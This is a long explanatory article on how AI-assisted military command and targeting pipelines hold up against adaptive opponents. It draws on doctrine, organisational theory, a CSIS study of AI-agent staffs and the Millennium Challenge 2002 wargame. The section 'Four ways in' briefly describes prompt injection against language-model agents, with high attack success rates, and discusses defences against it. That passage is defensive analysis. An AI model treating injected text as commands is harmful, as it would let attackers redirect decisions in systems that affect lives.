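# How AI-assisted military command holds up against opponents who adapt

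## What an AI-assisted command pipeline is and how an opponent adapts to it

Command and control is the authority, people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. Much of its daily work runs through a command pipeline, the chain of steps from sensor data to an approved order. People or software can do these steps. Decision-support systems, software that sorts information or recommends actions to a person who decides, go back to the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the early ones as large decision trees. Developers have since moved to training models on data, so the software learns patterns in images, radio signals or text that nobody wrote down as rules. In an AI-assisted command pipeline, this newer kind of software does some of the steps.

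An opponent can study such a pipeline, hide from its sensors, feed it false information or learn its patterns. The force that owns it can notice this and fix the fault. People use "speed" for both how quickly each side makes these changes and how quickly the pipeline turns a sighting into a strike, but the two are different.

### One target, from sighting to assessment

The kill chain is the part of the pipeline that runs from finding a target to assessing it after the strike. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The "target" step covers ranking, recommending and approving, which software and people share in different ways.

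Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying an investigation by The Economist, describes a scenario for Maven Smart System, the American military's targeting software. In the scenario, a missile launcher drives past a house in Iran, and a resident mentions it on Telegram.

The post enters the pipeline alongside satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. People still decide most of what the sensors collect. The U.S. Air Force expects commanders to set priorities and have some idea of what a sensor may find before they task it. Software can suggest changes to that plan. Lattice, a command-and-control platform from the American company Anduril, can recommend sending a drone for another look when the incoming data are poor, according to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), which relies on Anduril's own description.

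Software does much of the detecting, because sensors now produce more data than analysts can look through. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles and weapons in the feeds, and language software reads posts and intercepts. In the launcher scenario, Maven matches the Telegram post with satellite data on emissions from military radios. Some products also raise an alert when a condition set by the user comes true. These detections and alerts are only candidates.

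Staff then have to identify and locate the candidate. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what it intends to do. Software helps by merging reports that disagree. If radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 miles per hour and a camera gives 38, both readings may well be of the same vehicle. Engineers have had to write a rule for each such pairing of sensors, but Davidovic expects agents built on large language models to work out from context whether readings match. Positive identification remains a formal decision, and without it the Air Force has no valid target. Meanwhile the launcher keeps driving, and if the sensors lose it, staff may have to identify it again or even start over and find it.

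Target rankings depend on priorities that commanders have set. The joint force commander, who directs all the services in an operation, can declare some targets so important that aircraft will leave other work to attack them. Software can apply these kinds of priorities to a long list of targets. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfielded design for the Brazilian armed forces that would rank targets by criteria such as the window of opportunity and the forces available.

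At the recommending step, Maven weighs the available aircraft and weapons and presents a commander with options, according to Al-Monitor's (2026) account of a Pentagon demonstration. For anything larger than one launcher, the options are courses of action, each a complete way of carrying out the mission. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) divides this planning into four tasks that software could help with: analysing the mission, developing courses of action, analysing them and choosing one.

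Before approving a target, officers check it against the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, and consider the expected harm to civilians. The U.S. Air Force notes that the step that includes these checks can be the longest in the process. The joint force commander can delegate approval to the air component commander, who can delegate it further down. Software can reduce the human role to very little. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with representatives of Palantir, the company behind Maven, that a person can approve a target and leave the system to connect sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve targets and pass them on.

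Once a strike is approved, a user can order it in Maven and watch the result through surveillance feeds, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Under U.S. Air Force procedure, the weapon's operator must still receive and understand the order. Maven can also estimate the damage afterwards, but the Air Force warns that damage assessment may lag behind the rest of the cycle because someone must first collect and analyse fresh intelligence. The delay matters once an opponent starts to adapt, because a force learns from the assessment that a method has stopped working.

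Maven may save a lot of labour. According to Hvylya, a retired colonel who led its development at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps said the system let staffs plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people. This is a developer's claim about staff size, and it is not evidence of how well the plan would work against an enemy who had watched the previous operation.

### Where the person stands

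The phrase "human in the loop" is imprecise because the human may be at any of these steps. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposes describing individual functions as autonomous, rather than whole systems. On this view, software that tracks a target a human has already identified is much less troubling than software that finds the target and hands the tracking to a human.

Davidovic argues that an agent built on a language model can choose which sensor to task next, interpret an ambiguous report, break a commander's goal into smaller goals and remember what worked before. Software used to stop at each of these points for a person to decide. If the agent has already made all these decisions when it presents a recommendation, the person who approves it is judging a picture that the agent put together. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far such use has gone, and finds no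 public evidence that Lattice runs on a language model. But the American AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement, weakens the position further. The problem predates current software. *MCDP 6* (1996), a U.S. Marine Corps manual on command and control that the Corps still lists as current, observes that people who see an event themselves have a feel for how uncertain it is. People usually lose that feel when they get the report second-hand, and an impressive display makes a report look more reliable than it is.

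### Mission command and detailed command

Who may act on the pipeline's output depends on the style of command. The U.S. Marine Corps describes two styles that respond differently to uncertainty in war. Detailed command tries to reduce uncertainty by gathering as much information as possible at the top and sending down precise orders. The senior commander makes the decisions and tells subordinates both what to do and how to do it. Mission command accepts uncertainty and needs less information. The commander tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how.

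The Prussian army developed mission command after Napoleon defeated it at Jena, when reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The U.S. Army adopted the idea as doctrine. Its *ADP 6-0* (2019) justifies mission command on the grounds that no single person can be well enough informed to make every important decision in combat. Enemy forces may behave in ways the planners did not foresee, and the subordinate who sees this first should be free to act on it.

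The U.S. Army accepts the tighter control of detailed command for operations that many units must time closely together, such as an air assault or a river crossing under fire, and uses looser control for a pursuit. An adaptive opponent would look for the weaknesses of detailed command. The force reacts slowly to change because information has to travel to the top and orders have to come back down, and it does badly when someone cuts the connection.

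In practice the American army leans towards detailed command more than its manuals do. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) criticised the 2019 doctrine for failing to confront this tendency. AI could strengthen it, since a headquarters that can watch every vehicle on one screen will be tempted to direct every vehicle. The Marine Corps had already noted that detailed command tends to rely heavily on technology. But the same software can put a targeting decision on a soldier's phone, as in the Palantir trials, so the force chooses whether to use it to centralise decisions or delegate them.

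### Boyd's loop

Most military writing about AI and speed goes back to John Boyd (1927–1997), a U.S. Air Force pilot who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Observing means taking in information, and orienting means working out what it means and forming a picture of the situation. Each action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. The U.S. Marine Corps draws the usual lesson, that the side which cycles faster gains a little with every turn until the slower side is responding to a situation that no longer exists. Decision-support systems help with observing and orienting by turning raw data into a picture, and with deciding by ranking options.

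Boyd recommended a faster tempo than the enemy's as a means of disrupting the enemy's orientation. On a chart from his briefing *Patterns of Conflict*, reproduced by Slightly East of New (2010), a website on his ideas, he explained that the adversary becomes unable to form a mental picture that agrees with what is happening. INFORMS (2010), the American society for operations research, points out that the popular version of Boyd's idea, that the shorter loop always wins, is an oversimplification.

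*Speed versus Quickness*, from Slightly East of New, illustrates the difference with a hypothetical contest. Side B has inherently faster loops, but only side A can follow how the other side understands the situation. Despite B's speed, A holds the initiative because it controls the pace and shape of events. B's speed might win the initiative back, but only if A fails to press its advantage. Orientation, a side's picture of the situation, matters most in this account because it also guides where people look, and so shapes what they observe.

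Boyd's loop requires a commander to keep revising their picture of the situation. The U.S. Marine Corps tells officers to check or change that picture when new information disagrees with it, and admits that this is hard in the stress of combat. A trained model adds a further difficulty because its categories come from its training data, and it will keep sorting new information into them, very quickly, until somebody notices the mismatch and retrains it. The loop may run in minutes, but re-orienting it takes much longer because it depends on that noticing and retraining.

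### Robustness

A robust pipeline keeps working when things go wrong, but they can go wrong in very different ways. Let s(x) be the chance that the pipeline succeeds in situation x.

Random error is the ordinary failure rate, which tests measure by averaging s(x) over the usual mix of situations. For example, a hypothetical image model might recognise 95% of launchers. If its misses are independent, a second photograph cuts the miss rate from one in 20 to one in 400.

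Changes in conditions, such as snowfall or a move to a desert where the model has little training, alter the mix of cases the model handles. Its average performance may drop a long way without anyone intending it, and training data from the new conditions will usually help.

Against an opponent who searches for the worst case, the relevant figure is the minimum of s(x) over all the situations the opponent can bring about, rather than its average. If the model misses launchers under a certain netting, the opponent needs to find that out only once and can then put the netting on every launcher. A model that scored 95% would then score close to zero. The second photograph would not help, because it shows the same netting.

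Here, a pipeline is robust against an opponent to the extent that its worst-case performance stays near its average. A high test score gives almost no information about robustness, because two pipelines with the same average can have very different worst cases, which only someone trying to break them will find. Braga and colleagues propose testing their own design for both, measuring the quality of its recommendations against expert judgement and, separately, the share of deliberate attacks that succeed.

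To find the pipeline's worst case, an opponent needs time, access and a way to see whether a trick worked, and some worst cases would take too many resources to bring about.

### Four ways in

An opponent can attack the start of the pipeline with false inputs. In the launcher scenario, an enemy could deliberately produce both clues, the Telegram post and the radio signal, with a phone and a transmitter on an old truck. The two sources would seem to confirm each other even if one person had arranged both. Language models also allow a new kind of attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read so that it treats them as commands. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on groups of communicating agents succeeded up to 100% of the time when designers had left out adequate safeguards. They recommend accepting commands only from authenticated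 members of the chain of command and isolating outside data. That should help against forged orders, but it does little against a real radio signal from a fake launcher, because the sensor reports the signal correctly.

An opponent can stop data or orders from getting through by jamming a drone's video, cutting a cable or disabling the launcher's radios for a while. Staff who lose track of a target may have to return to an earlier step, so an interruption of a few minutes can cause a much longer delay. A force under detailed command suffers most because its units wait for instructions, while units under mission command already know their objectives and can carry on.

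An opponent can also get around a planning tool without tampering with it, by making a move the tool did not consider. The tool compares courses of action against enemy behaviour supplied by its designers or its training data, and the option it ranks best may be useless against other behaviour. Older software is limited because engineers have to think of an alarm condition before they can program it. A commander using language-model agents still has to think of a new concern, but Davidovic argues that these agents loosen the limit because the commander can state the concern in plain words during an operation.

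Fixed rules and timetables help an opponent who learns them. The air tasking order, which assigns missions for joint air operations, normally covers 24 hours, and the U.S. Air Force usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare one. About five orders are in progress at any moment, counting the one that staff are assessing. An enemy who moves every two days will often be gone before a planned strike arrives. The Air Force has a quicker procedure, dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up during the day, but each such strike may take aircraft away from planned work and leaves less time to coordinate. Commanders can also change the length of the cycle. Fixed rules in software create a similar weakness, because an opponent who learns the threshold that triggers an alert can stay just below it. The Air Force uses the term "blind target servicing" for what happens when staff get lost in the daily rhythm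 and do little or nothing to anticipate the enemy's actions.

### Execution speed and adaptation speed

Execution speed is how fast a system runs through its existing steps. Adaptation speed is how fast a side changes its methods after the other side changes. The example below, invented for this reference along with its numbers, shows how much the two speeds can differ.

A force fields a method of finding and striking launchers. The opponent needs some time to find and field an answer, the counter time C. After that the method mostly fails, until the force has noticed the problem, fixed it and fielded the fix. That takes the correction time K. Then the opponent starts on the next answer. One full cycle lasts C + K, and the method works for C of it, so the share of time in which it works is

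C / (C + K).

Suppose the method succeeds 70% of the time before the opponent has an answer and 10% afterwards. Its average success rate is then 70% × C/(C + K) + 10% × K/(C + K).

If C is six weeks and the force corrects in two weeks, the method works for 6/8 of the time, or 75%, and average success is 55%. If the software is equally good but correction takes 26 weeks, the method works for 6/32 of the time, about 19%, and average success falls to about 21%.

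If a new tool cuts planning from 19 minutes to one, as in an American trial of AI planning tools, neither average changes, because planning time does not appear in the formula. The 18 minutes saved are about 0.03% of the six weeks the opponent needs to adapt.

Faster planning may still help by letting the force attack more often. If the slow corrector makes 300 attacks at a 21% hit rate while the quick corrector makes 100, the slow one gets about 64 hits, against 55 for the quick one. It also misses about 236 times, against 45. Whether the extra hits justify the extra misses depends on how many munitions the force has and who is where the misses land. More attacks also give both sides more evidence. The force may notice sooner that its method has failed, if somebody is assessing the strikes, and the opponent may work out the method sooner.

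The formula makes assumptions that won't hold in real wars. It assumes that C and K stay constant from one cycle to the next, and that the opponent begins a new counter as soon as the force fields each fix. It also assumes that success drops all at once, though it would probably decline gradually as the counter spread from unit to unit. The force does better than the formula predicts if the opponent responds slowly to a fix, and worse if the opponent gets quicker with practice. Finally, the formula assumes that the force has only one method at a time. A force that kept a second method ready, and switched to it the day it noticed the first had stopped working, would have a K close to the time it takes to notice.

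## What organisational theory predicts about procedure and hierarchy

Researchers have long studied how many methods an organisation, such as a military force, should keep ready and who should have the authority to switch between them. The best-known answers come from biology, industrial firms and nuclear power stations, so applying them to a targeting pipeline takes some care. But they are specific enough that evidence from a war could prove them wrong.

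### Counting moves and responses

W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats control as a game between two players. The first makes a move, which represents a disturbance, and the second sees it and picks a response. A table gives the outcome for every pairing of move and response, and the second player tries to get the same good outcome each time.

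Suppose a convoy has four responses, A to D, to eight enemy moves. Outcome *a* means the convoy arrives intact, and the other letters stand for losses and delays. The convoy's best choices are in bold.

| Enemy move | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | c | d | e |
| 2 | c | **a** | e | d |
| 3 | d | e | **a** | c |
| 4 | e | d | c | **a** |
| 5 | **b** | f | g | h |
| 6 | f | **b** | h | g |
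| 7 | g | h | **b** | f |
| 8 | h | g | f | **b** |

The table follows Ashby's main condition, that no outcome appears twice in a column. To keep getting outcome *a*, the convoy must use a different column for each enemy move. It has only four columns, so a fifth move forces a different outcome. In general, r moves and c responses produce at least r/c different outcomes, which here is 8/4 = 2. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. Most tables that meet the condition would force more than two outcomes.

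The convoy would arrive intact half the time if the enemy chose moves at random, but never if the enemy had read the table and used only moves 5 to 8.

Real responses often work against more than one move. Ashby allows for this by letting an outcome appear up to k times in a column, which lowers the minimum to r/(k × c). Four responses that each handle two moves could therefore be enough for eight moves. He compares a tortoise, whose shell blocks many kinds of blow without any reaction, with a fencer, who must see and parry each thrust. The number of options on a commander's screen is a poor measure of variety in this sense, because ten options that all fail against the same netting count as one.

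The responder must also act before the outcome starts to form, as a mouse must reach its hole before the cat's claws arrive. Where the response comes too late, Ashby suggests speeding up the messages. Faster software can therefore get a correct response there in time, but it can't add to the responses available.

In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and the manoeuvres of each can vary by a million bits a day (a bit is one yes-or-no distinction). Complete control would therefore take ten million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter, which gives 576,000 bits, less than 6% of that total. The general can also dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours, or 360,000 bits. Better sensors increase only the information coming in. To send out more orders, the general needs software that drafts them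 or subordinates who issue their own. The exercise exaggerates the problem, since many enemy manoeuvres don't need a separate response.

Ashby pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment, because it is a mathematical fact about tables. A war therefore could not refute the law, only the claim that a particular force failed because it lacked responses rather than, say, ammunition or trained crews.

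### Stable and changing conditions

Burns and Stalker (1961) argued in *The Management of Innovation* that how a firm should be run depends on how fast its markets and technology change. In a "mechanistic" firm, each person has exact duties, instructions flow downwards, and only those at the top are supposed to know the whole situation. In an "organic" firm, people redefine their duties as they work together, advice flows sideways, and authority over a problem goes to whoever knows most about it. Burns and Stalker held that the mechanistic form suits stable conditions and the organic form suits changing ones, because new problems don't come already divided up to match existing jobs.

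An engineer they quote said that once designers hand their drawings to the production department, any fault is production's responsibility, and the designers treat a reported design fault as an annoyance caused by the person reporting it. A targeting pipeline has a similar boundary between the people who build the software and the analysts who use it. If the builders dismiss an analyst's complaint about missed launchers as a user's mistake, the correction time grows and nobody works to shorten it.

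Burns and Stalker argued that neither the hierarchical nor the organic form is better in all conditions. Hierarchy settles everyday questions with little effort. Managers in organic firms often felt anxious about what others expected of them, and many wanted more clearly defined roles. The two forms are ends of a scale, so a firm can mix them.

The theory is hard to test. Kessler, Nixon and Nord (2017), in *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures*, reviewed the research and found that scholars had measured the two forms inconsistently, so their results are difficult to combine. It is also tempting to explain any defeat afterwards by saying that the structure didn't fit the conditions. A fair test would rate how often the enemy changed methods before looking at who won.

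### Agreeing too soon

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, gave a reason why organisations that learn from experience can lose the ability to change. Exploitation, which means refining existing methods, brings results sooner and more reliably than exploration, which means trying new ones, so an organisation that follows its results will drift towards exploitation. A staff can measure in one afternoon how many minutes a planning tool saves, but it finds out how useful a spare method was only after the enemy has countered the main one.

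March built a simulation of this. The world consists of 30 facts, each with one of two values. Fifty people start with random beliefs about them, and the organisation has an official code of beliefs that starts blank. People gradually adopt the code's beliefs, and the code gradually changes to match the beliefs of people who are right more often than it is. Nobody observes the facts directly. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, though some may be false. When people adopted the code quickly, the organisation generally ended up knowing less, because the code can improve only by drawing on people who disagree with it. The organisation ended up knowing the most when the code changed quickly and people were slow to conform to it.

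He then gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in every period. With a fixed membership, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell to the level of guessing. Everyone had come to agree, so when a fact flipped, nobody held the belief that had just become true. When each person had a 10% chance per period of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because they knew different things.

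AI could reduce disagreement within a headquarters or preserve some of it. If officers accept the software's recommendations and developers retrain it on those officers' decisions, officers and software will soon agree, much like the quick copiers in the simulation. Some disagreement survives if units can modify their own tools.

In March's simulation the facts change at random, whereas an enemy will change whatever the force relies on most, so the simulation probably understates the danger. In his second model, of competition, a higher average performance always improves the odds of beating a single rival, but more variable results don't help. Since most battles have two sides, this is a reason not to try unusual methods just for variety. But the model treats the rivals' performances as independent, and they aren't when one side is studying the other.

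### Accidents in systems without slack

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. In *Normal Accidents*, he argues that these systems combine two properties. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways outside the planned sequence. The other is tight coupling, where there is no slack between steps, so trouble in one passes straight to the next. In a system with both, several small faults can combine before anyone understands what is going on. Extra safeguards may make this worse by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

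Perrow charted many kinds of system by their complexity and coupling. He classed military early warning, like nuclear plants, as complex and tightly coupled, and "military adventures" as complex but loosely coupled. Software that connects sensor to weapon would make a campaign more tightly coupled, because it would reduce the hours a human staff takes between steps, when somebody may notice a mistake.

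He also saw a dilemma about authority. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate something odd, while tightly coupled systems need an immediate, rehearsed response, which calls for central control. He doubted that any organisation could provide both at once for a system that is complex and tightly coupled.

Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other researchers of the high-reliability school studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, including the flight decks of U.S. Navy aircraft carriers. In *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Weick and Roberts (1993) attributed the decks' safety record to crew members' constant attention to how their own actions affected everyone else's. The carrier studies found a strict formal hierarchy that loosened when flying became busy. Authority then moved to whoever had the relevant expertise, and a junior sailor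 could stop a landing that looked unsafe. Crews practised this constantly.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested the two schools against the history of American nuclear weapons, and the near-accidents he found brought him closer to Perrow's view. None of this research involved an enemy, who can look for two small faults that would otherwise coincide only by chance and cause both at the same time.

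### Three military versions

Historians and political scientists have made similar arguments about armies. Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985) follows command from the ancient world to Vietnam. He argues that armies have usually done better by arranging to work with less information than by trying to gather more. In 1806 Napoleon won at Jena without knowing that one of his marshals was fighting the main Prussian army a few miles away at Auerstedt. His ignorance didn't matter much because each corps could fight by itself. In Vietnam, American headquarters had helicopters, computers and a huge flow of reports, but van Creveld thought they understood the war poorly. The book's historical range is impressive, but he chose the campaigns himself, and Napoleon's corps had advantages besides their independence.

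In *Commanding Military Power* (2016), Ryan Grauer uses organisation theory to argue that an army gets more fighting power from the same soldiers and weapons when its command structure helps it manage uncertainty. His close studies of selected battles are good evidence of how a command structure affected decisions, but much weaker evidence of how often it decides the result.

Jon Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) deals most directly with software. Lindsay asks whether the military problem is stable and well defined, and whether the organisation handles information in a standardised or improvised way. Standardised systems do well on stable problems. His main example is the Royal Air Force's fighter control system in 1940, which had years of preparation, central plotting rooms and fixed procedures, and faced an enemy who had to fly across the Channel to reach targets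 in Britain. On a changing problem, the same standardisation can leave an organisation busy with its own routines. Lindsay draws on his own service with a special operations unit in western Iraq, where the information systems favoured raids on individuals while much of the war depended on local politics. He also describes how military users developed their own mapping software, which spread widely because it suited their work.

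Lindsay's cases are detailed because they draw on archives and first-hand observation, but there are only a few of them, and he classified each problem already knowing the outcome. Still, his account of 1940 is a reason not to read all this theory as a case against central control.

### What hierarchy does well

The British fighter system is an example of a central command sharing out scarce weapons. Without it, the air force would have had to keep aircraft patrolling everywhere in case of a raid. Controllers with a common picture of the air could hold squadrons on the ground and send them where the bombers were. The same applies to missiles. If two divisions each have five and the enemy attacks only one division, the other's five sit idle unless someone above both can move them.

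Hierarchy also keeps units from shooting at each other. In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) traces the disaster partly to a slow drift away from common procedures. Each unit had adopted habits that suited its own work but were dangerous when the units met, so the local adaptation that looks attractive in Burns and Stalker was part of the cause.

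A centre can also teach the whole force what one unit has learned. In March's simulation, people learn from each other only through the official code, so an organisation without a code that learns would gain nothing from its best members. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose using AI to condense field reports on the way up and distil guidance on the way down. Their article presents a framework but does not test it. The weakness of any such arrangement is that a centre can spread mistakes as efficiently as lessons, and an enemy who beats a method in one place can then beat it wherever the force uses it.

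### Three staffs for AI agents

The most direct attempt to redesign a headquarters around AI is a CSIS study, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025). It compared three possible replacements for the staff system that modern armies inherited from Napoleon's time. Benjamin Jensen, who led the work, argued in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) that headquarters have grown to handle more information, with diminishing returns and a risk to mission command.

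The Networked Staff keeps the usual sections, such as intelligence and logistics, but shrinks them and gives each an AI agent. The agents pass work directly to one another, and people review it. In the Relational Staff, several groups of agents each plan the whole operation, and a person, probably the commander, chooses among the plans. The Adaptive Staff organises a small team around planning, execution and assessment, with agents feeding the results of each back into the others.

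Jensen and Strohmeyer also describe how an enemy could attack each design. Cutting the links between agents would cripple the Networked Staff, which might also send conflicting orders because it has no superior to settle disputes. The Relational Staff depends on a few highly trained people, and an enemy could blackmail or kill them or jam their communications. The Adaptive Staff might stall while waiting for updates, or follow false ones.

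To test the designs, the team loaded more than 200 texts on the underlying sociology, military doctrine and Chinese campaigns into a software platform. They then gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and had the models score how each staff would do against three Chinese campaigns. Three workshops of about ten experienced officers discussed the output. Each design received 90 scores, with these averages:

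| Chinese campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer conclude that the Adaptive Staff wins across all scenarios, but by their own figures the Relational Staff won the landing. The three campaign averages reproduce the published overall figures for the Networked and Relational staffs, but they come to 4.23 instead of 4.39 for the Adaptive Staff, which would still lead.

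The larger problem is that the scores record models' opinions of the designs, and no staff of any design planned against a live opponent. The models that gave the scores had also helped to develop the designs and list their strengths, using texts by the theorists who inspired the designs. Repeating a prompt many times shows how consistent a model's opinion is, so the statistical significance that Jensen and Strohmeyer report is weak evidence that the opinion is right. The models did not score the existing staff, so the claim that small AI-assisted staffs produced more viable options faster than the old ones has no measured basis. The Pentagon's AI office funded the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose platform the team used. The two call their results "only illustrative" and ask for a long series of wargames between competing designs, the test needed to decide between them.

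### Predictions that could fail

The theories lead to four predictions about forces that use AI in command.

1. Once an opponent has countered a method, running the same steps faster won't restore the share of attempts that succeed. Ashby allows one exception, for responses that were right but arrived late. The prediction is false if a force speeds up its pipeline, changes nothing else, and sees its success rate recover against targets that it was already reaching in time.

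2. Correction time grows with the number of approvals between the person who first sees a method fail and the person who may change it. Against opponents who change quickly, detailed command should therefore do worse than mission command. Against opponents who change little, or where many units share a few weapons, it should do as well or better. Centralised forces that regularly field fixes as fast as decentralised ones, against similar opponents, would count against this. So would decentralised forces that win just as easily when the enemy stands still and weapons are scarce.

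3. A force that gives every unit the same software and forbids local variants will do well at first, then fall further and recover more slowly after the opponent adapts. If forces with many local variants take just as long to recover, March's simulation is a poor guide to war.

4. Where software has removed the pauses between steps, the worst failures will come from several small faults that combine before anyone steps in. Independent backups and junior staff with the authority to stop the process should limit the damage. The prediction fails if the worst failures mostly have one large cause, or if forces with these precautions suffer just as badly as forces without them.

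## Millennium Challenge 2002: a data-driven headquarters against a free opponent

Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American military wargame, held that summer, between a headquarters built around shared data and an opponent whom the organisers had promised a free hand. The headquarters did not use AI, but its designers wanted its database to provide much of what commanders now want from decision-support systems: a picture of the enemy good enough to predict his actions, and quicker decisions based on it. The wargame is therefore an early case of an opponent planning around what such a headquarters can see.

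In a wargame, Blue is one's own side and Red plays the opponent. In free play, Red may do anything its forces allow and may win. General William Kernan, who was in charge of the game, promised free play on the eve of it, and people have argued ever since about how freely Red was allowed to play.

### What the game was to test

Kernan led U.S. Joint Forces Command, a headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that worked out how the American services should fight together. Congress had ordered the game, and the command spent two years and $250 million on it. Myers (2002), one of the command's analysts, set out the thinking behind it in *Millennium Challenge 2002*. The main idea was the rapid decisive operation, a short campaign that would end a conflict with few lives lost and little money spent. It depended on effects-based operations, in which Blue would choose each military, diplomatic or economic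 action for the reaction it should produce in the enemy's leaders, and destroying enemy forces would matter less.

Choosing actions this way requires some ability to predict reactions. For this, the command relied on the operational net assessment, which combined a database with a method of analysis. Analysts would treat the enemy as a system of connected political, military, economic and social parts, find the most important connections, and list ways of acting on them. According to Myers, the hypothesis was that a better-organised headquarters, using such an assessment and effects-based operations, could carry out a rapid decisive operation against a determined enemy in 2007.

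A month after the game, Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, described to reporters an assessment less advanced than its name suggests (Kernan and Cash, 2002, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*). People had compiled it by hand, and the software to analyse it properly did not exist yet. Cash's team had tried to merge about seven intelligence systems and arrange the contents as a matrix of causes and effects. He admitted that two years earlier he had imagined a "smart box" that would take in a commander's problem and produce courses of action. Trying it had convinced him that the work needed much more human discussion.

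### How the command ran it

From 24 July to 15 August, 13,500 people took part at nine live training sites and 17 simulation sites, and 42 linked computer models tracked the forces. The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. A rogue general controlled much of a country that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue general with a Red team of 90. A separate group of controllers ruled on the results of attacks and could intervene.

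Van Riper had reason to be wary. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior people involved, describes a game held the year before. Controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The command then reported to Congress that the game supported its concepts.

Van Riper wrote the fullest account of Red's side for his superiors on 12 August 2002. The Pentagon declassified part of it 11 years after it was requested, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that campaigns for the release of government records. Van Riper was openly sceptical of the concepts and had set out to beat them, so his judgements need some caution. But he quotes the controllers' messages and rates how badly each problem would distort the results, often concluding that it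 hardly mattered.

Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) lists several advantages that Blue had before the fighting began. Blue's ships and advance forces entered the Gulf unopposed because the controllers had disallowed the mines and terrorist attacks that Red planned to use to delay them. Red could not start a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. because Blue lacked the staff to play around the clock. Blue also had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field until after 2007, such as an airborne laser.

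### Red's plan

Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept radio, mobile phone and satellite traffic. Red therefore used electronic channels only for urgent tactical messages and routine administration, and sent its most sensitive messages by courier. At airfields, control towers signalled to taxiing aircraft with flashing lights.

Couriers are too slow for a stream of detailed instructions, so Van Riper used mission-type orders, which mission command depends on. He relied on his senior officers, who had long known one another, to fill in what the orders left out. He wanted to command his forces without directly controlling them. Blue would then have little to intercept, and Red's units could carry on if Blue cut their communications.

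Red also tried to make the situation hard to interpret. It obscured the relationship between the rogue general and his country's Supreme Leader, and its terrorists, pirates and fishing company had separate aims. An assessment based on cause and effect would struggle with this, since pressure on the general might not influence the others. The controllers stopped Red from pursuing this ambiguity for the first two days because the civilian officials on Blue's side had too little time to deal with it.

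On 23 July, Blue sent Red a formal demand that threatened force. A declaration dated 25 July set eight conditions and gave Red until 10 a.m. Eastern time on 27 July to comply. According to Zenko, the last condition was surrender. Van Riper took the deadline to be the hour of Blue's attack. He tried twice to open talks and failed. The American government had recently adopted a policy of striking threats before they materialised, and he decided to apply it to Blue.

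On 26 July Red rehearsed its attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, keeping them over land. Blue did not react. Early the next morning Red watched a second group of Blue amphibious ships pass through the strait, and Van Riper concluded that he had to strike first. Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives headed for the fleet. The volume of missiles overwhelmed Aegis, the radar and missile system that protects American warships. Van Riper told Zenko that the whole attack took five or perhaps ten minutes.

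### What Blue already had on file

Blue's analysts had more or less described the attack 12 days before it happened. Van Riper quotes an intelligence summary dated 15 July, which noted that Red was flying groups of aircraft over water. The analysts judged that Red was practising how to time missiles launched from the surface and the air to reach an important American ship at almost the same moment.

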